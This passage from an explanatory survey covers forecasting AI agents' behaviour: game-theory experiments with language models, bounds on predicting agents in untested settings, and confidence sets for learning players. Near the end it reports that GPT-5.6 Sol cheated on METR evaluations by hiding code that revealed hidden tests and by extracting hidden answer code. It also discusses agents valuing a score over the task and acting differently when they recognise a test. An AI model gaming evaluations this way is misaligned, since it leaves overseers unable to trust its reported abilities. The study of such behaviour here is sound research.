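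Counting every trial as independent also overstates the evidence. All 20 repetitions of a condition used the same 30 past moves, so each game had only ten separate histories at each level of randomness. When the researchers allowed for this repetition, the margin of error around each model's overall score was typically about four times as wide. A fairer test would draw a new history for every trial and compare the model's choice with the best response to the moves in that history.

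In an older experiment with opponents that were easier to exploit, Zheng and colleagues had their six models play rock-paper-scissors, with extra points when rock beat scissors. In equilibrium, players choose paper half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time. Both models and people played the three moves about equally often. This is consistent with rationality, since each move is the best response to another. The sample prompt also gave no figures for the payoffs, so a model had to learn them from earlier rounds.

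In the more useful part of the experiment, each model played three 50-round games against each of two simple programs. One program repeated a winning move, and after a loss it switched to the move that beats its last one. The other repeated a losing move, and after a win it switched to the move that its last one beats. Both programs followed these rules 80 per cent of the time after a win or a loss and played at random after a tie.

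| Average wins minus losses over 50 rounds | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| Six models | 4.5 | −6.4 |
| A player who knows the rule | about 30 | about 30 |
| A player who chooses at random | 0 | 0 |

The models' losses to the second program are hard to defend as rational. Random play would have broken even on average, and a model that began with the wrong idea of its opponent had 50 rounds to correct it. After losing, many of the models usually switched to the move that their previous move beats, whichever program they faced. Prior beliefs strong enough to survive all those rounds could in principle justify this habit, but it seems far more likely that the models failed to learn from their results. Results also varied widely between models, with DeepSeek-R1 finishing about 20 behind and Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly ahead.

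### Agents that learn about each other

When both players are learning, neither faces an opponent who follows a fixed rule, so it is less obvious that play will settle down. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) gives conditions under which it does. The paper's theorem and experiment support different claims.

The theorem covers agents that play the same game repeatedly and see every action. Each agent starts with a finite list of strategies that the others might be following and updates its beliefs about them by Bayes' rule. In each round, it picks one strategy at random according to those beliefs and follows a best response to it. Kang assumes that the true strategy is on the list and that the agent's beliefs converge on it, or on others that would make no difference to the agent's future payoffs. After enough rounds, play then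 stays close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The theorem does not cover some games with no equilibrium in single actions, such as rock-paper-scissors.

Kang chose random picks because a language model's output is partly random. Responding to one guess instead of weighing them all is a mistake, but Kang shows that the expected loss, as a share of the range of payoffs, is no larger than the chance that two separate picks would differ. If the agent assigns 90 per cent probability to one strategy and 10 per cent to another, the loss is at most 18 per cent of the range. If the probabilities are 99 and 1 per cent, it is at most 2 per cent.

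None of this proves that any actual language model meets the conditions. Kang argues that the conditions are plausible, citing research in which models learn from examples in their prompts in a roughly Bayesian way. Even if a model did meet the conditions, the prediction would rule out little behavior, because a repeated game usually has so many equilibria.

The experiment used two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five games with two or three actions per player, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which two firms decide when to run promotions. Each condition had 20 runs of at least 200 rounds. The copies used one of three procedures:

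- They chose an action directly, with the model's reasoning switched off.
- They predicted the opponent's next action and then responded to it.
- They inferred the opponent's whole strategy and then planned ahead.

Kang predicted that the second procedure would often reach an equilibrium of the single-round game, but that the third would generally be needed to sustain cooperation through the threat of later punishment. The experiment could have refuted this prediction, but Kang reports that the simulations support it.

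In the third procedure, however, the model only picks the opponent's strategy from a list of labels. A separate program then simulates several plans against that strategy and selects the one with the highest payoff. Any success is therefore the joint result of the model and the program, and the model has no chance to make reasoning errors in choosing a plan. To test whether the model itself best responds, an experimenter would have to let it choose the plan.

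## Forecasting behaviour in settings that were not tested

A model that finds the best response in every game an experimenter sets will eventually face an untested game, and a forecaster must then predict its behaviour from what it did elsewhere. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how far such predictions can go in the simplest case, in which one agent acts on its surroundings and no opponent reacts to it. Even in this case, perfect knowledge of how a rational agent behaved in the old setting may not rule out any behaviour in the new one.

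### Several models that fit the same data

Bellot and colleagues treat the agent as if it had a causal model, a set of relevant variables and how each depends on the others, and took the action with the highest expected utility in that model. Utility lies between 0 and 1, and the forecaster can observe it. The model must also give correct probabilities for the consequences of each action in the old setting, a requirement called grounding. Grounding seems reasonable for an agent trained extensively there.

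The model, like a belief, only has to fit the agent's choices. *General agents contain world models* (2025) supports the assumption with a method for deriving such a model from an agent's goal and its rule for choosing actions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains that the derived model is more accurate for agents that can handle longer tasks. For goals made of n steps in sequence, the error in each estimated probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

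Suppose an AI agent answers complaints for a shop. It can offer a refund or an apology, and knows nothing about the individual customer. Utility is 1 if the customer is satisfied and 0 otherwise. Among customers who paid for express delivery, a refund satisfies 90 per cent and an apology 30 per cent. The shop decides to give everyone express delivery, and the forecaster wants to know whether the agent might start to apologise.

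The old data may not be enough to predict what the agent will do in the new setting. Customers who paid for express delivery may be unusual, perhaps because they were in a hurry, and nobody has seen how other customers would react to getting it. The agent's model implies some prediction of their reaction, but the agent's past choices don't reveal that prediction because none of those choices depended on it.

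### Weak and strong predictability

An agent is weakly predictable in a new setting if the forecaster can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if the forecaster can rule out all but one. To rule out an action, the forecaster needs to know that another action is better in every model that fits the old data.

Let the new setting fix a variable at the value z, and let c be what the agent sees before it acts. Bellot and colleagues prove that the forecaster can exclude action a* exactly when some other action a satisfies

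E_a[Y | c, z] · P_a(c, z) / (P_a(c, z) + 1 − P_a(z)) − (E_a*[Y | c, z] · P_a*(c, z) + 1 − P_a*(z)) / (P_a*(c, z) + 1 − P_a*(z)) > 0,

where Y is utility, and E_a and P_a are the averages and probabilities in the old setting when the agent takes action a. The first fraction is the least the agent could expect from a, and the second is the most it could expect from a*. If the inequality fails for every a, there is always a model that fits the data and in which a* is better than a.

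The shop's agent sees nothing before it acts, so both denominators equal 1 and the condition becomes

E_a[Y | z] · P_a(z) − (E_a*[Y | z] · P_a*(z) + 1 − P_a*(z)) > 0.

Grounding determines what the agent expects from customers who already had express delivery. The agent may believe anything about other customers, so the forecaster has to allow for it believing that a refund would satisfy none of them and an apology would satisfy all of them.

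| Customers who had express delivery | Least a refund could be worth | Most an apology could be worth | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.81 | 0.27 + 0.10 = 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 40 per cent | 0.36 | 0.12 + 0.60 = 0.72 | −0.36 |

The forecaster can rule out an apology in the first case but not the second, although the two replies did equally well in both. The margin is positive only if more than 62.5 per cent of past customers had express delivery.

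With a third reply, an agent can be predictable without being strongly predictable. Suppose the third reply is a voucher, which satisfies 70 per cent of express customers. If 90 per cent of past customers had express delivery, a refund beats a voucher by at least 0.81 − 0.73 = 0.08, so only the refund is left and the agent is strongly predictable. If 80 per cent had it, the lower bound on that margin is −0.04, so the forecaster can exclude the apology but not the voucher.

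Real agents don't always find the best action. Bellot and colleagues allow for this by requiring the margin to exceed λ, the smallest difference in utility that the agent reliably acts on. If λ is 0.1, the forecaster who had excluded both the apology and the voucher can exclude only the apology.

### A medical agent

In Bellot and colleagues' main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for patients whose blood pressure is at one of two levels. It has exact information on how well each treatment works in the current population, where 40 per cent of patients are at level 1. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients who also take a drug that fixes blood pressure at level 1.

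The data don't settle whether to forecast treatment 1 at level 1. Treatment 1 has worked for everyone who received it there and treatment 0 for half, but two models that fit all the data disagree about what the drug would do for the other 60 per cent.

| | Treatment 0 works for | Treatment 1 works for |
|---|---|---|
| Patients already at level 1 (both models) | half | all |
| Patients moved to level 1, first model | none | two thirds |
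| Patients moved to level 1, second model | all | none |
| Everyone, first model | 20 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Everyone, second model | 80 per cent | 40 per cent |

The margin is −0.4 for excluding treatment 0 and −0.8 for excluding treatment 1, so the forecaster can exclude neither. Without any data, both margins would be −1. If the system's probabilities may also differ from the true ones by up to a tenth, the margins fall to about −0.55 and −0.88. If more than two thirds of current patients were at level 1, with the same success rates there, the forecaster could exclude treatment 0.

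The agent may also know less about the new setting than this. Bellot and colleagues prove that if it learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, no data about its past behavior can exclude any action. If it also learns that 90 per cent of the new patients have high blood pressure, its margins are at least −0.55 and −1, and these bounds still do not exclude any action.

### Getting more from the old settings

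Tests in settings that partly resemble the new one help to forecast behaviour there. Suppose the shop plans to give everyone both express delivery and gift wrapping. In the past, 40 per cent of customers had express delivery, 90 per cent had gift wrapping, and 36 per cent had both. If the satisfaction rates are the same as before, the margin for excluding an apology is −0.42. Suppose instead that the shop first runs a trial in which everyone gets express delivery, and the agent learns how its replies work there. If 90 per cent of the trial's customers have gift wrapping, the margin rises to 0.44.

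Knowledge of causes can have an even larger effect. If the agent knows that the shop used to assign express delivery by lottery, it knows that the customers who received it were not unusual. It then expects everyone to react as they did, so the margin is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, however few of them there were.

An experimenter who can change the setting at will may be able to recover the agent's whole causal model. Levine illustrates this with an agent that chooses between treatments A and B. The experimenter varies how common a hidden condition is, tells the agent, and notes the frequency at which it switches treatments. Both treatments must have the same expected utility in the agent's model at that frequency. Suppose the agent believes that A cures half of all patients and that B cures 20 per cent of those without the condition. If it switches at a frequency of 50 per cent, it must believe that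 B cures 80 per cent of those with the condition.

Richens and Everitt proved that repeating this step recovers an approximately correct model in almost all cases if the agent chooses nearly optimally after every change. But the proof assumes that the experimenter can get unlimited, exact answers about how the agent would act, and Levine lists the number of experiments needed in practice as an open problem. The experimenter must also know the agent's utility, because otherwise many combinations of model and goal fit the same behavior, as with the agent and its umbrella.

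The bounds of Bellot and colleagues have similar limits. They don't account for sampling error, and they don't cover an agent with a fixed prohibition, such as one trained never to offer refunds above a certain sum, regardless of expected utility. They also assume a system without feedback, which excludes most repeated games.

### Confidence when players learn from data

In a game, the forecaster also has to consider what players think the others have learned. Liang (2020), in *Games of Incomplete Information Played By Statisticians*, studies players who see the same data about payoffs but may interpret it differently. Liang assumes that each player's belief about payoffs comes from a list of reasonable ways to learn from the data. Every player is certain of this, certain that the others are certain of it, and so on.

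Before the players see any data, the forecaster can calculate two probabilities for an action. The lower is the chance that the data will make the action rationalizable for every combination of beliefs they allow, and the upper is the chance that the data will make it rationalizable for at least one. Liang calls the range between them a confidence set. The forecaster can exclude the action only if both probabilities are close to 0. If both are close to 1, seeing the action would almost certainly not refute the forecaster's assumptions.

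In one of Liang's examples, a seller owns a good worth either 0 or 1 and can pay a fee to offer it to a buyer at a fixed price. If the two have the same belief about its value, paying the fee is never rationalizable. A sale would require the buyer to think the good is worth at least the price and the seller to think it is worth no more than that. Since their beliefs match, both would have to value it at exactly the price, and the seller would do better to keep it and save the fee.

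Now suppose both learn from records of 20 past goods, each with ten measured attributes. They know that a good is valuable if every attribute falls within some acceptable range, but they don't know the ranges. Liang's confidence set for paying the fee is then 0 to 0.99. The records will almost certainly allow the two to disagree, so the forecaster can't rule out an attempt to trade. The upper number falls toward 0 with more records and rises toward 1 with more attributes.

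This matters for AI agents that read the same long documents. Two copies of one model probably learn from them in the same way. If each copy is certain of this, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on, the two numbers are equal, and the forecaster is unsure only about which data the agents will see. Agents from different companies have more room to disagree.

In Liang's other example, two governors each choose a strong or weak lockdown against a disease whose growth rate they estimate from case counts. A strong lockdown is rationalizable if they know that the disease spreads quickly. With 100 days of data, the confidence set for a strong lockdown runs from 0.99 to 1 if the noise in the counts has a standard deviation of 10, and from 0.08 to 0.99 if it is 100. But even the narrower set rules out neither choice, because a weak lockdown is the best response to a weak lockdown and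 so is always rationalizable too.

Liang also gives a guarantee for small samples. Suppose the governors see n direct measurements of the growth rate β, each with a standard normal error, and their initial estimates lie between −η and η. If β is above 1, where a strong lockdown starts to be worthwhile, then

lower probability ≥ 1 − (√(2/(πn)) + (β + η)/(n + 1)) / (β − 1).

With η = 1 and 100 measurements, this is at least 0.89 if β is 2. Small disagreements matter a great deal when β is near 1, so if β is 1.1, the formula gives a lower bound just below 0, which guarantees nothing.

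As the amount of data grows without limit, both probabilities approach 0 for any action that is not rationalizable in the limit, as long as all the methods on the list learn at comparable speeds. Beliefs of every order then converge together, so doubts about payoffs at high orders can't overturn the prediction. If the list includes arbitrarily slow learners, the range for the seller's fee can stay nearly as wide as 0 to 1 however many observations the players share.

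### Carrying a fitted model to another game

These results allow for every belief that fits the data, even very odd ones. A forecaster can make the stronger assumption that the agent's preferences and typical mistakes stay the same from one game to the next. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this with three games about shared resources and risks. Its statistical model estimates a language model's preferences and errors together from choices in one game, then predicts the language model's choices in another. The statistical model is not given the persona the language model was told to adopt or any choices from the second game.

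The transferred model generally predicted choices at least as accurately as the intended optimal policy, and it always gave higher probability to the choices that occurred. It is fairly easy to do better than the optimal policy on probability, because that policy allows for no mistakes and so scores badly whenever the agent makes one. A model fitted to the collective-risk game predicted overall outcomes in the other games better than the optimal policy did, but one fitted to the common-pool resource game predicted outcomes in the public goods game less well than the policy did.

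A harder test also changes the kind of agent. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (2026) trains its predictors on agents that use different language models but share the surrounding software. It then tests the predictors on hackathon entries that share a language model but differ in their prompts and control logic, with 0 to 16 observed games for each entry. Forecasters who expect to meet other companies' agents should test their own methods similarly, because success with familiar agents may depend on features that the new ones lack.

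### Actions that the forecaster left out

All these methods start from a list of actions, and the bounds also require data on what happens after each one. An action that the agent has never taken could be worth anything from 0 to 1 in its model. Suppose the shop's agent discovers that it can ask unhappy customers to withdraw their complaints. The forecast that it will offer a refund may then be wrong, but the forecast that it won't apologise still holds, because a refund is still better than an apology.

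When a forecaster's list of options is incomplete, forecasts of what a single agent will not do are more likely to stay correct than forecasts of what it will do. Forecasts of what an agent will not do are less reliable in a game. In the opening game, when the opponent had a fourth option, the row the forecaster had excluded became the agent's only rationalizable one.

The forecaster can look for actions missing from the list by reading the records of trial runs and putting any unlisted action in a separate category. If that category is empty, this is only moderate evidence that the list is complete. An agent that takes an unlisted action in 3 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance of taking none in 100 runs, and a new setting may offer options that the trials did not.

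### Valuing the score over the task

The agent may also care about something other than the utility the forecaster observes. Training often rewards a score that stands in for the intended task, and the two may agree in every case checked so far. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use the example of an AI system that answers questions about the weather. Suppose the developers score its answers against a station's instruments. A system that aims to be accurate and one that aims for a high score would give the same answers until the wind gauge jams at zero. Then the first will give its best estimate of the wind, while the second will report that there is none. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training based only on feedback about behavior can guarantee the honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

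Bellot and colleagues extend their bounds to an agent that pursues a proxy for the observed utility. In the medical example, if the system counts at least 90 per cent of the patients who recover as successes, the margins fall to −0.64 and −0.82. This assumption alone can never exclude an action, because the system might also count every patient who stays ill as a success. The forecaster also needs a limit on that error. In the shop where 90 per cent of customers had express delivery, if the agent counts at least 90 per cent of satisfied customers and at most 10 per cent of dissatisfied ones as successes, the margin for excluding an apology is still about 0.30.

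Nobody had such limits when METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its current suite, introduced in January (METR, 2026), has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people an estimated eight hours or more.

GPT-5.6 Sol often raised its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR counts such runs as cheating, and detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores those runs.

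| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the lowest of three estimates for GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and the highest at 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. METR regards none of the three as robust, because leaving out the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what the suite can measure reliably. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 was not significantly ahead of its rivals.

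Suppose a forecaster had predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would complete at least half of all tasks that take a skilled person 50 hours. On these estimates, the forecast is right if cheating counts as success and wrong if it counts as failure. The cheating doesn't show that the model was irrational, since extracting the answer is a good choice for an agent that values only its score. It also doesn't prove that the model values only its score, because METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat.

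An agent may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a finite set of tests may then be unable to single out one explanation of the agent's behaviour. Suppose the variable that the new setting fixes is that the agent is not being tested. This was true in almost none of the old observations, so the margin is close to −1 and the bounds also don't let the forecaster rule anything out. Trials that the agent can't distinguish from ordinary use would help.

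### A template for a forecast

A forecast about an untested setting should state four things before the agent acts. Here they are for the shop, where 90 per cent of past customers had express delivery and all customers soon will.

| Part of the forecast | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actions listed | Every action, the rule for sorting the agent's output into them, and a category for the rest | Refund, apology, or other; a message that offers money back counts as a refund |
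| Payoffs assumed | What the agent values, the evidence for this, and the smallest difference it acts on | 1 if the customer tells an independent caller that they are satisfied, 0 if not; differences below 0.1 may not matter |
| Actions excluded | Each excluded action and the reason | Apology, because a refund is better by at least 0.44 in every model that fits the data |
| Refuting observation | The result, the number of trials and the allowance for mistakes | Apologies in 11 or more of 100 separate complaints, allowing for mistakes in 5 per cent |

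The evidence for the payoffs could come from trials in which the agent can raise its recorded score without satisfying the customer. If it does so, the forecaster should change the assumed payoffs before making the forecast. If many of the 100 replies fall under "other", the list of actions was inadequate, and a low count of apologies is weak evidence of whether the agent prefers refunds.
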